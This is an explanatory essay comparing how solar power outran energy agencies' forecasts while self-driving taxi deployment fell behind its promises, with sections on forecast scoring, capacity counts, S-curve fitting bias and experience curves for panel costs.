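# Why solar power outran its forecasts and self-driving cars fell behind theirs

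## The two cases and how to judge a deployment forecast

Forecasts for solar power and self-driving cars failed in opposite directions. For about two decades, energy agencies and analysts expected far less solar power than the world built. In the 2010s, car makers, technology companies and commentators promised driverless cars nearly everywhere within a few years, but most places still have none.

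The world added 605 gigawatts (GW) of solar panels in 2025, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025*. The figure comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes energy statistics and outlooks. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The new panels brought the installed total to about 2,800 GW, and the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) ranks solar first among all power technologies by capacity. Thirty countries each installed more than 1 GW that year.

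Driverless cars operate on a much smaller scale. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported that Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, had 13 operating areas in the United States in November 2026. The country has nearly 400 metropolitan areas. In each one Waymo serves, its cars cover about 50 to 350 square miles, according to Bloomberg figures reproduced in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026), and the whole fleet has about 3,800 vehicles. Waymo says it provides more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* (Kothari) reports that Tesla runs robotaxis in eight cities in Texas and Florida, but all eight are in or next to places where Waymo already operates.

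### Four kinds of forecast

People use the word "forecast" for at least four kinds of statement, and these go wrong for different reasons.

A scenario is a calculation of what would follow from stated assumptions. An energy agency might assume that governments keep their present policies and add no new ones, then work out how many solar panels the world would install by 2040. The number can be far off even if the arithmetic is correct, because governments did add policies. The agency can reply that it never called the number the most likely outcome. That is a fair reply to a single miss, but a weaker one if the assumptions fail in the same direction in edition after edition, since ministries and investors who need a number for 2040 will use the scenario's number whatever the agency calls it. Anyone scoring a scenario therefore has to check whether the assumptions held and whether the result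 would have been right if they had.

A statistical projection extends a pattern in past data. Solar generation rose from 256 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2015 to 2,778 TWh in 2025, according to the energy think tank Ember's annual *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), and it has lately doubled about every three years. At that rate, solar would pass the world's total 2025 electricity output, about 31,700 TWh, around 2036. Demand will have grown by then, but solar growth has to slow at some point, and past growth alone can't establish when. A forecaster who assumes it will slow too early, perhaps out of caution, will predict far too little solar power, while one who assumes it will never slow will eventually predict more than the total demand for electricity.

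An expert's probability is harder to refute. If an expert gives a driverless taxi service a 20% chance of opening in some city by a certain date, and it opens, the expert may still have been right, because events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. The test is the expert's calibration over many questions: about a fifth of the events given a 20% chance should occur. Forecasting researchers often use the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. Lower scores are better. A 20% forecast scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the service opens and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it does not, but only the average over many questions tells much about the expert. Loose wording also commonly makes forecasts hard to judge. "Opens" might mean rides for the company's own staff, for people on a waiting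 list, or for anyone with the app.

A company's target is what the firm intends to do. Managers use it to organise work and to attract investors, customers and staff, so they have reason to pick a date at the early end of what seems possible. Targets also tend to leave out whatever other people control. Waymo planned to start commercial service in London in September 2026, but *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (Popa, 2026) reported that it still had no permit on the 15th of that month, although it had just opened its fourth new American city in two weeks. Other targets have no date, so nobody can ever score them as wrong. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said that the company eventually plans to have two million Cybercabs, its two-seat cars without steering wheel or pedals, in the United States. Kothari advises scepticism, given Tesla's record with big numbers.

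### Capability, cost and deployment

Forecasts also differ in whether they predict capability, cost or deployment. Capability is what a technology can do under given conditions, and cost is what a buyer pays for a unit of it. Deployment is real use at a stated scale, place and level of supervision, not a demonstration or a product announcement.

A forecaster can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another. Sataua notes that Waymo's cars had driven themselves on freeways for years before the company began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. Someone who correctly predicted the freeway driving, but assumed the service would follow at once, would have predicted the service years too early.

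Cost is also an unreliable proxy for deployment. Panel prices had little to do with when Chinese developers built in 2025. According to the IEA, developers rushed to finish projects in the first half of the year and slowed down in the second because the government switched from long-term fixed tariffs to competitive auctions in June. In the same year, solar additions fell in the United States, while India commissioned almost 50 GW. Even an exact figure for world panel prices would not have been enough to predict deployment in all three countries.

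### Scoring a miss

The simplest way to score a forecast is to count how many years early or late the outcome came. Suppose someone in 2015 had forecast 1,333 TWh of solar generation for 2025. Ember's data show the world reached that amount in 2022, three years early. Now suppose someone in 2016 had expected driverless ride services in 13 American metropolitan areas by the end of 2021. Waymo reached 13 around September 2026, nearly five years late. If the event still has not happened, the score is a minimum. A promise of driverless cars in every American city by the end of 2020 is almost six years late so far.

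A second score is the ratio of the forecast for a given year to that year's outcome. The solar forecaster's ratio is 1,333 ÷ 2,778, or 0.48. At the end of 2021, only one American metropolitan area, Phoenix, had a driverless service open to the public, so the imaginary car forecaster's ratio is 13 ÷ 1, or 13.

Years and ratios can give very different impressions of the same error, and the growth rate is the reason. For anything that grows at a steady percentage, the two are connected by

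years early = doubling time × log₂(outcome ÷ forecast).

Solar generation doubles every three years, so a forecast of half the true figure is off by three years. World electricity demand grows at about 3% a year and takes about 23 years to double, so a forecast of half the true demand would be off by 23 years. Its author would deserve a much worse reputation than the solar forecaster, even though both were wrong by the same ratio. In a fast-growing field, then, a large proportional error may come from a fairly small error of timing. The three-year error is still serious for a grid planner, who has been told to expect half the solar power that will arrive.

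Both scores treat the forecast as a single number. Careful forecasters also give a range, and the third test is whether the outcome fell inside it. For example, the 605 GW of solar capacity added in 2025 falls just outside an 80% range of 400 to 600 GW. One miss is not a sign of a bad forecast, because an 80% range should miss one time in five, but if half of a forecaster's ranges miss, they are too narrow. A range of 100 to 1,500 GW would have passed the test but been too wide to be useful. Statisticians therefore use the interval score, which penalizes both width and misses. For an 80% range, it is the width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome fell outside, and lower is again better. The narrow range scores 200 + 10 × 5 = 250 and the wide one 1,400, so the narrow range does better despite missing. Scenarios and company targets usually come without a range, so this test can't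 be applied to them.

### Which outcome?

All of this depends on agreement about what happened, and sources disagree about how much solar was added in 2025. The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), another intergovernmental body, counted 511 GW, according to pv magazine Australia's *Global solar additions reached record 511 GW in 2025, says IRENA* (2026). Elshurafa's *Trends in global solar photovoltaic installation in 2025* reports counts of 647 GW from Ember and 605 GW from the IEA. The IEA's own Photovoltaic Power Systems Programme (IEA PVPS), a research collaboration, counted 698 GW, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA PVPS*.

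Part of the spread probably comes from two ways of rating a solar plant. Panels produce direct current, and an inverter turns it into the alternating current the grid uses. Developers often fit more panels than the inverter can handle at full sun, so a plant's alternating-current rating is lower than its direct-current rating. For China alone, the IEA counted close to 370 GW of additions, while the Chinese energy administration counted somewhat over 315 GW in alternating-current terms, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA*.

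The same article mentions an earlier IEA forecast that solar additions would average around 540 GW a year through 2035. The table below treats 540 GW as a forecast for 2025 and tests the 400 to 600 GW range against the same four counts. It only illustrates the arithmetic, because an average over a decade is not a forecast for 2025.

| Who counted | Added in 2025 (GW) | Installed by end of 2025 (GW) | Ratio for a forecast of 540 GW | Range of 400–600 GW |
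|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRENA | 511 | about 2,400 | 1.06 | inside |
| IEA | 605 | about 2,800 | 0.89 | outside |
| Ember | 647 | about 2,900 | 0.83 | outside |
| IEA PVPS | 698 | about 3,000 | 0.77 | outside |

The forecast was slightly too high on IRENA's count and up to 23% too low on the other three. It makes sense to score forecasters against the count they use themselves, which for the IEA is 605 GW. Gaps of this size make little difference when a forecast is wrong by a factor of five, but they matter a lot for judging whether forecasters have recently improved.

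### Capacity and generation

A plant's capacity, measured in gigawatts, is the most power it can produce at one moment, and its generation, measured in terawatt-hours, is the energy it produces over a period. A 1 GW plant that ran at full power for all 8,760 hours of a year would generate 8.76 TWh. Solar panels generate far less than their capacity would allow because of night, cloud and low winter sun. The world had about 2,200 GW of solar panels at the start of 2025 and 2,800 GW at the end, or 2,500 GW on average. At full power, they would have generated about 21,900 TWh that year, but they generated about 2,800 TWh, or 13% of that.

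Solar, the largest power technology by capacity, supplied only a little over 8% of the world's electricity in 2025, or nearer 9% by Ember's data. Coal supplied 34% and gas 21%, according to the IEA. Nuclear reactors still generated slightly more electricity than solar with a small fraction of its capacity. Someone who predicted in 2015 that solar would supply less than a tenth of the world's electricity ten years later would have been right, but wrong to conclude that it would remain a minor part of the world's generating capacity.

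Solar looks different again when measured by growth. Its output rose by about 600 TWh in 2025, which the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* ranks as the largest structural increase in one year for any generation technology. According to Ember, that increase met three-quarters of the net rise in electricity demand. Even a forecast that additions will stay flat at 540 GW a year, which sounds like stagnation, would mean another 5,400 GW within ten years, nearly twice the world's total installed solar capacity at the end of 2025.

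### Levels of automation and the operational design domain

With cars, the corresponding difficulty is what counts as self-driving. SAE International, an engineers' association that writes standards for the vehicle industry, sorts driving automation into six levels:

- Level 0: a person does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency.
- Level 1: the car either steers or controls its speed, and the person does the rest.
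- Level 2: the car does both, and the person must supervise it the whole time.
- Level 3: the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the person may look away but must take over when the system asks.
- Level 4: the car drives itself under certain conditions and, if it meets trouble, gets to a safe stop without a person's help.
- Level 5: the car drives itself wherever and whenever a competent human could.

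A 2015 prediction of "self-driving cars by 2020" was correct if Level 2 counts as self-driving, since several manufacturers were selling such cars by then. It was correct only in a few suburbs of Phoenix if the term requires Level 4, because Waymo opened a driverless service to the public there in late 2020. It was wrong if the term requires Level 5, which no car has reached even now.

Supervision can differ even within one company's service. Kothari writes that Tesla's robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area have supervising drivers because of California's rules, so a count of the places where Tesla offers robotaxi rides is one higher than a count of the places where it offers them without a driver. Waymo's cars have nobody at the wheel, but remote staff can help when a car runs into problems. Because of that help, Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute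 of Technology, prefers the term "highly automated". "It is not autonomous driving," he told Sataua. On SAE's scale, a car can take remote advice and still be Level 4, as long as the remote staff don't drive it.

The "certain conditions" in Levels 3 and 4 are the vehicle's operational design domain, meaning the roads, areas, speeds and weather in which its makers intend it to drive itself. One Level 4 service may keep to dry streets in a single district while another takes freeways in the rain. A company can widen its domain step by step or lose part of it. On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after several entered a construction zone. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market that had them but continued to serve city streets, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways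 after ban in California* (2026).

City counts, the usual measure of progress for these services, are a crude guide to any of this. They also vary by source. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that Waymo was in 14 cities at the start of September, before Las Vegas opened, while the company's figure in November was 13 operating areas, probably because it groups neighbouring cities together. Five of those 13 areas had freeway rides on 10 November and none did a few days later, but the count stayed at 13.

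## How energy forecasters underestimated solar

In 2010, the IEA's annual *World Energy Outlook* projected that the world would have 294 GW of solar panels by 2030, which required adding an average of less than 15 GW a year. The world had more than 294 GW by 2016, according to *Solar Power*, an essay from the Breakthrough Institute, an American environmental think tank. In 2025 alone, the world installed more than twice that amount.

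Other editions had the same problem. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, plotted the solar projections from 13 editions of the outlook against what the world installed. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth?* quotes his finding that every edition since 2002 had "assumed the sector would hardly grow or even contract". "The sector" here means yearly installations. If those stay flat, total capacity still rises, but in a straight line. Each edition started from a higher level than the last, since the world had built more panels in the meantime, and projected another nearly flat line.

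The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical arm of the Department of Energy, has a longer and more mixed record. The Breakthrough Institute reviewed the EIA's outlooks going back to the first, in 1979.

| EIA outlook | Solar's projected share of US electricity | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1.5% in 2020 | on course for 1.5% in 2017 |
| 1990 | nearly 0.7% by 2010 | 0.07% in 2010, about 0.7% in 2014 |
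| 2000 | 0.02% by 2020 | 1.3% in 2016 |
| 2010 | 0.03% by 2035 | 1.3% in 2016 |
| 2015 | 1.1% by 2040 | over 1.1% in 2016 |
| 2018 | 8.2% by 2040 | not yet due |

In 1979 the EIA expected solar to enter the mainstream sooner than it did, but its figure for 2020 was not far off. The 1990 projection of solar's share in 2010 was ten times too high. Solar's share then grew tenfold in four years, reaching the projected level in 2014.

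The EIA's 2010 outlook looks the worst of all. It projected 0.45 GW of solar by 2035, but the United States passed 1 GW by the end of 2011, according to Freeing Energy's *The U.S. government is really bad at predicting the growth in solar*. Some of this gap probably comes from differences in what was counted, since the 0.03% share projected for 2035 was less than half the share that solar already had in 2010 on the Breakthrough Institute's figures, and Freeing Energy reports that the EIA began to include rooftop systems in its models only in 2016. However, leaving out rooftop systems can hardly explain a factor of forty.

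By 2018 the EIA had changed course and projected a ninefold rise in solar output between 2016 and 2040. The Breakthrough Institute called this "highly optimistic". Such a rise requires average growth of less than 10% a year. American solar output grew by at least 20% in 2025, according to TaiyangNews.

### What solar specialists expected

Solar specialists, like the agencies' modellers, underestimated solar. *Expert Assessments of Future Photovoltaic Technologies* (Curtright, Morgan and Keith, 2008) reports structured interviews in which 18 solar experts gave probabilities for future panel prices, a method called expert elicitation. The experts thought it very likely that some type of panel would cost $1.20 per watt by 2030, but only seven gave better-than-even odds that any type would reach $0.30. By April 2019 the cheapest panels sold for $0.22 per watt, according to Freeing Energy.

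The experts as a group were clearly too pessimistic, since eleven of the eighteen gave a 50% chance or less to something that happened more than a decade before the deadline. One outcome is weak evidence about any single expert's calibration.

In 2009 and 2010, researchers at Harvard asked seven experts for low, middle and high estimates of solar costs in 2030. By 2019 the price was already below what they had expected for 2030. The panel was small, and its members may all have been influenced by the years just before the interviews, when more expensive materials had raised solar costs.

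Critics of this kind of exercise think it relies too much on technical specialists. An expert on solar cells may know a lot about efficiency but little about subsidies or factory finance, which also affect the price. The critics propose consulting technical experts and people who understand public policy and how buyers adopt new products in turn, so that each group can revise its estimates in light of the other's. In a pilot study, forecasters who were briefed on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than forecasters who received no help. Forecasters tend to be overconfident, so wider ranges are an improvement. But they don't establish that the forecasts became more accurate, and a wider range around a middle estimate that is far too high may still miss the actual price.

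Forecasters can also ask experts about a technology's characteristics instead of its future costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues (2024), who ask experts how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation has to be customized. The researchers then look up how quickly costs have fallen for technologies with similar ratings. When they checked the method against past costs of onshore wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, 83% to 100% of the projected ranges overlapped with the real ones. This test was done in hindsight, though, and experts who know that solar panels became cheap may rate them differently from experts who don't.

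### What went wrong inside the models

Energy agencies mostly use large models of the whole energy system. Many of these calculate the cheapest mix of power plants that meets demand, subject to policies and technical limits. If the modellers enter too high a cost for solar, the model will select other sources and add only as much solar as policies require.

The IEA's cost assumptions for solar were much too high. According to Hoekstra, its 2004 outlook assumed a capital cost for 2030 that was around ten times the actual cost in 2016. Hoekstra admits that this doesn't explain why the assumptions were so bad. *The momentum of the solar energy transition*, a 2023 modelling paper, suggests several reasons. Modellers relied on outdated cost data, which was too high because prices were falling every year. Many also left out experience curves, so building more panels in their models didn't make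 later ones cheaper. And some set a cost floor, a price below which solar could never fall. Once the market price drops below that floor, the projected cost is too high for every later year.

The same paper mentions caps on deployment. A model that always picks the cheapest option can unrealistically switch a whole country from coal to solar in a single step, so modellers limit how much of a technology can be installed each year or in total. These limits are sensible in principle, but if modellers base them on past installations, they restrict the projected growth of a technology that is doubling every few years. Once the technology hits the cap, cutting its assumed cost won't raise the forecast.

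Assumptions about storage costs may also have lowered the forecasts. Hoekstra heard from people close to the modellers that solar use in the model "explodes" when they leave out the cost of storing power for the night. But Hoekstra estimates that storage is not an issue until solar supplies about 20% of electricity, and the IEA's projections flattened out at shares far below that. If storage costs were the reason, the modellers were counting them too early.

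Finally, the agencies held policy fixed in their forecasts. The EIA generally assumed that governments would keep their present laws, and that tax credits would therefore end on their scheduled dates.

These errors reinforce each other. A high starting cost and an expiring subsidy lead to few projected installations. Even in a model that includes an experience curve, few installations keep the cost high, so solar hardly grows in the projection. The next edition starts from a larger installed total but uses the same method.

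### Why an S-curve fitted early comes out too low

Other forecasters work directly from the growth data instead of modelling the energy system. Many technologies spread along an S-shaped curve, with roughly exponential growth at first, the largest yearly increase near the middle and a levelling off towards a ceiling. Forecasters can estimate the ceiling by fitting such a curve to the data so far. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), a doctoral thesis at Oxford, found that this estimate is usually too low when the technology is still young.

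The simplest S-curve is the logistic curve:

Q(t) = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here Q is the amount in use at time t, L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate and t₀ is the midpoint, when the technology reaches half its ceiling. Long before the midpoint, the exponential term is much larger than 1, so the formula is nearly the same as

Q(t) ≈ L e^(−kt₀) × e^(kt).

This is exponential growth. Early data give a good estimate of k, which sets how steeply the curve rises. But they can't separate the ceiling L from the midpoint t₀, because the two appear only in the combination L e^(−kt₀). A forecaster can double the ceiling, move the midpoint later by ln 2 ÷ k years, and get almost exactly the same early curve.

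Suppose k is 0.3 per year and a technology stands at 5 units today. The midpoint is about ten years away if the ceiling is 100 units, and about six and a half years away if it is 40.

| | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years ago | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Today | 5 | 5 |
| In ten years | 51 | 30 |
| In twenty years | 96 | 39 |

The two histories differ by at most about 8%. If the yearly figures scatter by 10%, nobody can reliably tell which curve is right. Raising the second curve's growth rate from 0.300 to 0.308 also removes most of the difference. But the forecasts for twenty years ahead differ by a factor of more than two.

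Ambiguity alone could produce errors in either direction. To find out which is more common, Wagenvoort simulated 10,000 histories, each with a known ceiling and 50 yearly data points, and fitted curves to them. When the technology had reached 5% of its true ceiling, the median fitted ceiling was 0.4 times the true one, and the middle half of the results lay between 0.2 and 0.55 times. The fitted midpoint came about three years too early. The bias lasted until the data covered 30% to 40% of the curve. The fitted curve still matched past data well because the early midpoint compensated for the low ceiling, so a forecaster would not have noticed the error by checking the fit.

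Non-linear least squares, a more common fitting method, did better at the median, estimating 0.7 times the true ceiling, but the middle half of its estimates ranged from 0.2 to 20 times the ceiling. The spread is probably lopsided because a few slow years at the end of the record look like the start of levelling off, while a few fast years leave no sign of a ceiling, so the estimate can take almost any value. Forecasters who discard the absurdly high estimates, as most people would, are left mainly with low ones.

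None of this directly explains the IEA's flat lines, which came from an energy-system model. But yearly additions on a logistic curve peak at the midpoint. The IEA projected in edition after edition that additions would stay flat or shrink from then on, which in effect meant that solar had already reached its midpoint.

Wagenvoort also tried to correct the bias by simulating many histories with the same growth rate and scatter as the real data, measuring how far their fitted ceilings fell below the true ones, and scaling up the real estimate accordingly. For solar, this gives 9,035 GW by 2030, compared with 6,699 GW in the IEA's 2023 scenario for reaching net-zero emissions. Wagenvoort presents the solar estimate as an illustration. The correction worked well in simulations with little scatter, but the real solar data have about five times as much scatter as the main simulations.

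### A test on 120 technologies

A second part of the thesis, written with colleagues, has a stronger empirical basis. The researchers collected 1,362 data series and narrowed them down to 120 technologies, from medieval monasteries to mobile phones, that had reached at least 80% of their estimated ceiling. They then made forecasts using only the data up to an earlier date and compared them with what followed.

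The researchers used a slightly asymmetric S-curve, in which growth peaks at about 46% of the ceiling and tails off more slowly than it built up. They calculated a probability for each possible curve, starting from what is typical of other technologies, rather than choosing a single best fit. For 68 of the technologies, they could test forecasts made when the technology had reached 5% of its ceiling. The typical error was less than a factor of two, even though some of these forecasts looked a hundred years ahead. The forecast ranges were at first somewhat too narrow at the top, so the researchers widened them.

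The method estimates that today's solar use is between 0.3% and 14% of its eventual ceiling. The median forecast for 2050 is about 80,000 TWh a year, with a 90% range of 13,000 to 470,000. The top of that range is nearly fifteen times today's total electricity output, and it's hard to imagine a use for that much power. The method doesn't account for demand, cost or competing technologies, and solar's growth has been so close to exponential that the data barely constrain how high the ceiling could be.

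Even the bottom of the range is almost five times what solar generated in 2025, and it is higher than the median of 7,700 TWh in the 1,837 scenarios that the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change collected for its last full assessment. The method's median forecast for wind in 2050, about 5,000 TWh, is below the typical scenario, so the method doesn't simply favour renewables. But the 120 technologies all succeeded, and the researchers chose the shape of the curve after looking at the technologies' full histories. Both choices probably make the method look better than it would on a new sample that included failures.

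### Were they only scenarios?

The agencies usually defend their projections as scenarios under current policy and say they can't predict what governments will do. Freeing Energy summarizes a 2016 EIA paper that gives a similar defence.

This defence partly holds for forecasts of volume. American tax credits, state quotas for renewable power and payments for rooftop electricity all added to solar's growth. If a forecaster assumes that a credit will lapse and Congress renews it, the forecast will be too low. The rule therefore tends to produce underestimates as long as governments keep extending their support.

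Errors in the cost forecasts are harder to attribute to policies missing from the models, because a tax credit changes what the buyer pays but doesn't directly change what a panel costs to make. The agencies could answer that it does so indirectly. The Breakthrough Institute describes how subsidies in Germany and elsewhere helped the Chinese solar industry grow, and how that industry then drove prices down, consistent with the experience curve. So some of the error in cost does come from policies that nobody had put into the models.

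This answer works only if the models would have produced lower costs once someone entered the right policies. A model without an experience curve would have given the same cost for solar whatever Germany did, and a model with a cost floor could not have gone below it. The EIA itself lists its failure to foresee the price drop as a reason for its errors, separate from the policy rule.

Other evidence suggests that the policy rule was not the main problem with the cost estimates. Fourteen of the experts whom Curtright and colleagues interviewed estimated prices under four policy scenarios, so they could assume more support than existing law provided, but the group was still too pessimistic. More recent forecasters have made similar mistakes. A study reported by pv magazine found that about half of the published projections of solar costs for 2050 were no lower than today's prices. Some were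 30% higher than the roughly $500 per kilowatt that a large solar plant cost in 2023. *Clean technology cost projections*, a 2025 data paper, warns that using such figures can bias modellers' scenarios.

Wind is a rough comparison, because American wind power also depended heavily on tax credits and state rules. In 2010 the EIA projected 64 GW of wind by 2017, but the actual figure was 89 GW. The projection was 28% too low, a much smaller error than the one for solar in the same outlook. If assuming that policy would stay fixed had been the whole problem, the two errors should have been more alike, though the solar projection ran to 2035 and the wind figure only to 2017.

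Policy explains a good part of why forecasters underestimated how much solar would be built, and some of why they overestimated its cost. Much of the remaining error comes from how they modelled cost, and calling the results scenarios rather than forecasts doesn't excuse that.

### Who came closer

Simple statistics predicted the cost of solar power better than experts did. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, published in 2013, forecast solar costs using only cost data from 1977 to 2009 and the assumption that costs would keep falling by a steady percentage each year. It treated a recent rise in costs as a temporary departure from the trend. It predicted that power from home systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030. Power from large new plants did cost about 6 cents on average in 2020, by IRENA's count,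 although power from home systems generally cost more.

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked earlier expert estimates and statistical forecasts based on past data against the 2019 costs of several energy technologies. The medians of the statistical forecasts were closer to the real costs, and their ranges included those costs more often. The experts were nevertheless more confident, giving narrower ranges for 2030. But even the statistical methods underestimated progress for almost all the technologies.

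Extending the growth trend in solar generation would have produced forecasts that were too high. Solar's share of world electricity rose almost ninefold in six years, from 0.15% in 2010 to 1.3% in 2016. At that pace it would have reached about 35% in 2025, four times the actual share. Growth did slow, but much later and more gently than the IEA had projected.

Around 2018, the Breakthrough Institute warned against this kind of extrapolation. It pointed to signs of stalling in Italy, Greece, Germany and Spain, and argued that solar would probably remain a small part of the energy system. It was right that the early growth rate would not last, but solar's share of the world's electricity still rose about sixfold between 2016 and 2025. A method like Wagenvoort's, which lets growth slow at an uncertain date, avoids both mistakes in principle, but nobody will know for some years how well it forecasts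 solar.

### The plateau at 540 GW

The IEA now publishes a medium-term forecast as well as its long-term scenarios. In October 2025 it forecast nearly 600 GW of new solar worldwide that year, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth*. The IEA later counted 605 GW, so the forecast was very accurate, though most of the year was already over when it was made.

The agency forecast slightly lower additions from 2026 to 2028 than in 2025, then over 600 GW in 2029 and nearly 700 GW in 2030. The total for 2025 to 2030 was about 3,600 GW, which leaves roughly 570 GW a year for 2026 to 2028. The agency had cut its forecast for the United States by 140 GW and for China by 129 GW, mainly because of policy changes. It raised its forecasts for India and the Middle East, but not by enough to make up for the cuts.

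The *World Energy Outlook* that followed is more pessimistic. In its Current Policies Scenario, solar additions stay near their 2024 level, averaging 540 GW a year until 2035. pv magazine reports that the IEA attributes this largely to the growing difficulty of integrating solar into power grids.

The latest forecast of flat annual additions has better reasons behind it than the earlier ones in Hoekstra's chart, though their record makes it look suspicious. Solar is now large enough to strain some grids, and support has weakened in both China and the United States. Annual additions grew by only about 12% in 2025, while solar generation had grown by an average of 27% a year over the previous decade. The forecast may still be too low, but some slowdown has already begun, which was not true in 2010.

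Other forecasters disagree widely. The table shows what their figures imply for the next few years, starting from about 2,800 GW at the end of 2025. The 2025 forecast from GlobalData, a consulting company, was also reported by pv magazine.

| Forecast | Installed by end of 2030 (GW) | Average added per year, 2026–2030 (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalData | 4,800 | 400 |
| IEA, Current Policies Scenario | 5,500 | 540 |
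| IEA, medium-term forecast | 5,800 | 600 |
| Additions keep growing 12% a year | 7,100 | 860 |
| Wagenvoort, corrected S-curve | 9,000 | 1,250 |

On the forecasting website Metaculus, 39 people predicted how much solar capacity would be added in 2030 alone. Their median forecast was 1,305 GW, with a range of 823 to 2,154 GW. The IEA's figure for that year, nearly 700 GW, is below that range.

Solar additions in 2026 will be an early test of the IEA's forecast, which puts them at roughly 570 GW. If additions grow by 12% again, they will reach about 680 GW. Counts of the 2025 additions differ by more than this 110 GW gap, so a fair test has to use the IEA's own count.

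## Why solar panels kept getting cheaper

Solar panels have been getting cheaper for nearly seventy years, with a few interruptions. In 1956 a watt of solar capacity cost $256, or about $1,910 in 2013 money. By 2013 it cost $0.82. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives these figures and contrasts them with the price of coal, which has fluctuated for 150 years without any long-term trend.

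### Wright's law and Moore's law

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright published a study of what aeroplanes cost to build. He found that the cost of each plane fell by a roughly constant percentage every time the total number built doubled. Researchers have since found the same pattern in many other products and call it Wright's law, or the experience curve. As a formula, it is

C = C₁ × Z^(−b)

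where C is the cost of one unit, Z is cumulative production, C₁ is the cost when Z equals 1, and b sets how quickly the cost falls. If Z doubles, the cost becomes C₁ × (2Z)^(−b), which is 2^(−b) times what it was before. The learning rate is therefore

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b).

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimated an exponent of 0.38 for solar panels, which gives a learning rate of 23%. Earlier studies of solar panels averaged a learning rate of about 20%, equivalent to an exponent of about 0.32.

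Moore's law began as a prediction by Gordon Moore, later the head of the chip maker Intel, that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling every couple of years. Forecasters now use the name for any cost that falls by a fixed percentage a year, however much the industry produces:

C = C₀ × e^(−μt)

Here t is time in years and μ is the yearly rate of decline. For solar panels μ is about 0.12, so the cost falls by about 11% a year.

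The two laws have very different implications for policy. Under Wright's law, a government can make panels cheaper by paying people to install more of them. Under Moore's law, it could save the money and wait. But past data can hardly tell the laws apart. Suppose that cumulative production grows at a steady rate r, so that Z = Z₀ × e^(rt). Putting this into Wright's law gives

C = C₁ × Z₀^(−b) × e^(−brt)

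which is Moore's law with μ = b × r. For solar panels, Lafond and colleagues found b = 0.380 and r = 0.318, and the product is 0.121. When they ignored production and measured the yearly decline directly, they also got 0.121.

Solar production has grown unevenly, which should make it easier to separate the effect of production from the effect of time. Under Wright's law, a year of unusually high production should bring an unusually large drop in cost. But cumulative production is a running total, so it smooths out much of the variation and closely tracks time.

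### The rule applied to 2010–2025

The world had about 40 GW of solar panels in 2010 and about 2,800 GW at the end of 2025. Most of the panels ever made are still in use, so installed capacity is a fair substitute for cumulative production. Capacity grew 70-fold, or about 6.1 doublings. At a learning rate of 20%, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, so panels should have become about 75% cheaper (0.8^6.1 ≈ 0.25).

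Prices fell further than the calculation predicts. According to *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026), a panel cost roughly $2 per watt in 2010 and about $0.26 by 2023, a fall of about 87%. The 2023 price was about half the $0.50 that the calculation gives for 2025. The learning rate would have to be at least 28% to match the actual fall.

Part of the gap comes from starting in 2010. A silicon shortage between 2005 and 2008 had pushed prices well above their long-term trend, so some of the later fall was a return to that trend. Wright's law also describes costs, while prices include profit margins, which shrink when manufacturers compete harder. The rest may be ordinary error, since it is fairly normal for an experience curve to be off by a factor of two after 15 years.

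### How to put error bars on a trend

Farmer and Lafond worked out how large such errors should be. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

log C(t) = log C(t−1) − μ + n(t)

Each year the cost falls at the average rate μ, plus or minus a random shock n. The shocks are permanent. After a bad year, the forecast starts again from the higher cost, and nothing pulls it back to the old trend line. If a forecaster estimates μ from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the error in the logarithm of cost has a variance of

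K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The τ inside the brackets comes from future shocks, which pile up. The τ²/m comes from the forecaster's uncertainty about the true average rate, since any mistake in μ repeats itself every year. With only a few years of data, this part soon dominates.

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly improved, among them transistors, beer and dozens of industrial chemicals. For each possible year in each record, they estimated the trend from the six years of data up to that point and forecast the cost up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

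The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were larger. The predicted errors matched the real ones well once the researchers let part of each year's shock carry over into the next. At the longest horizons, technologies improved slightly more slowly than forecast. Like Wagenvoort's test, this one slightly overstates the method's accuracy because it covers only successes. Nuclear power was one of the 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond left out.

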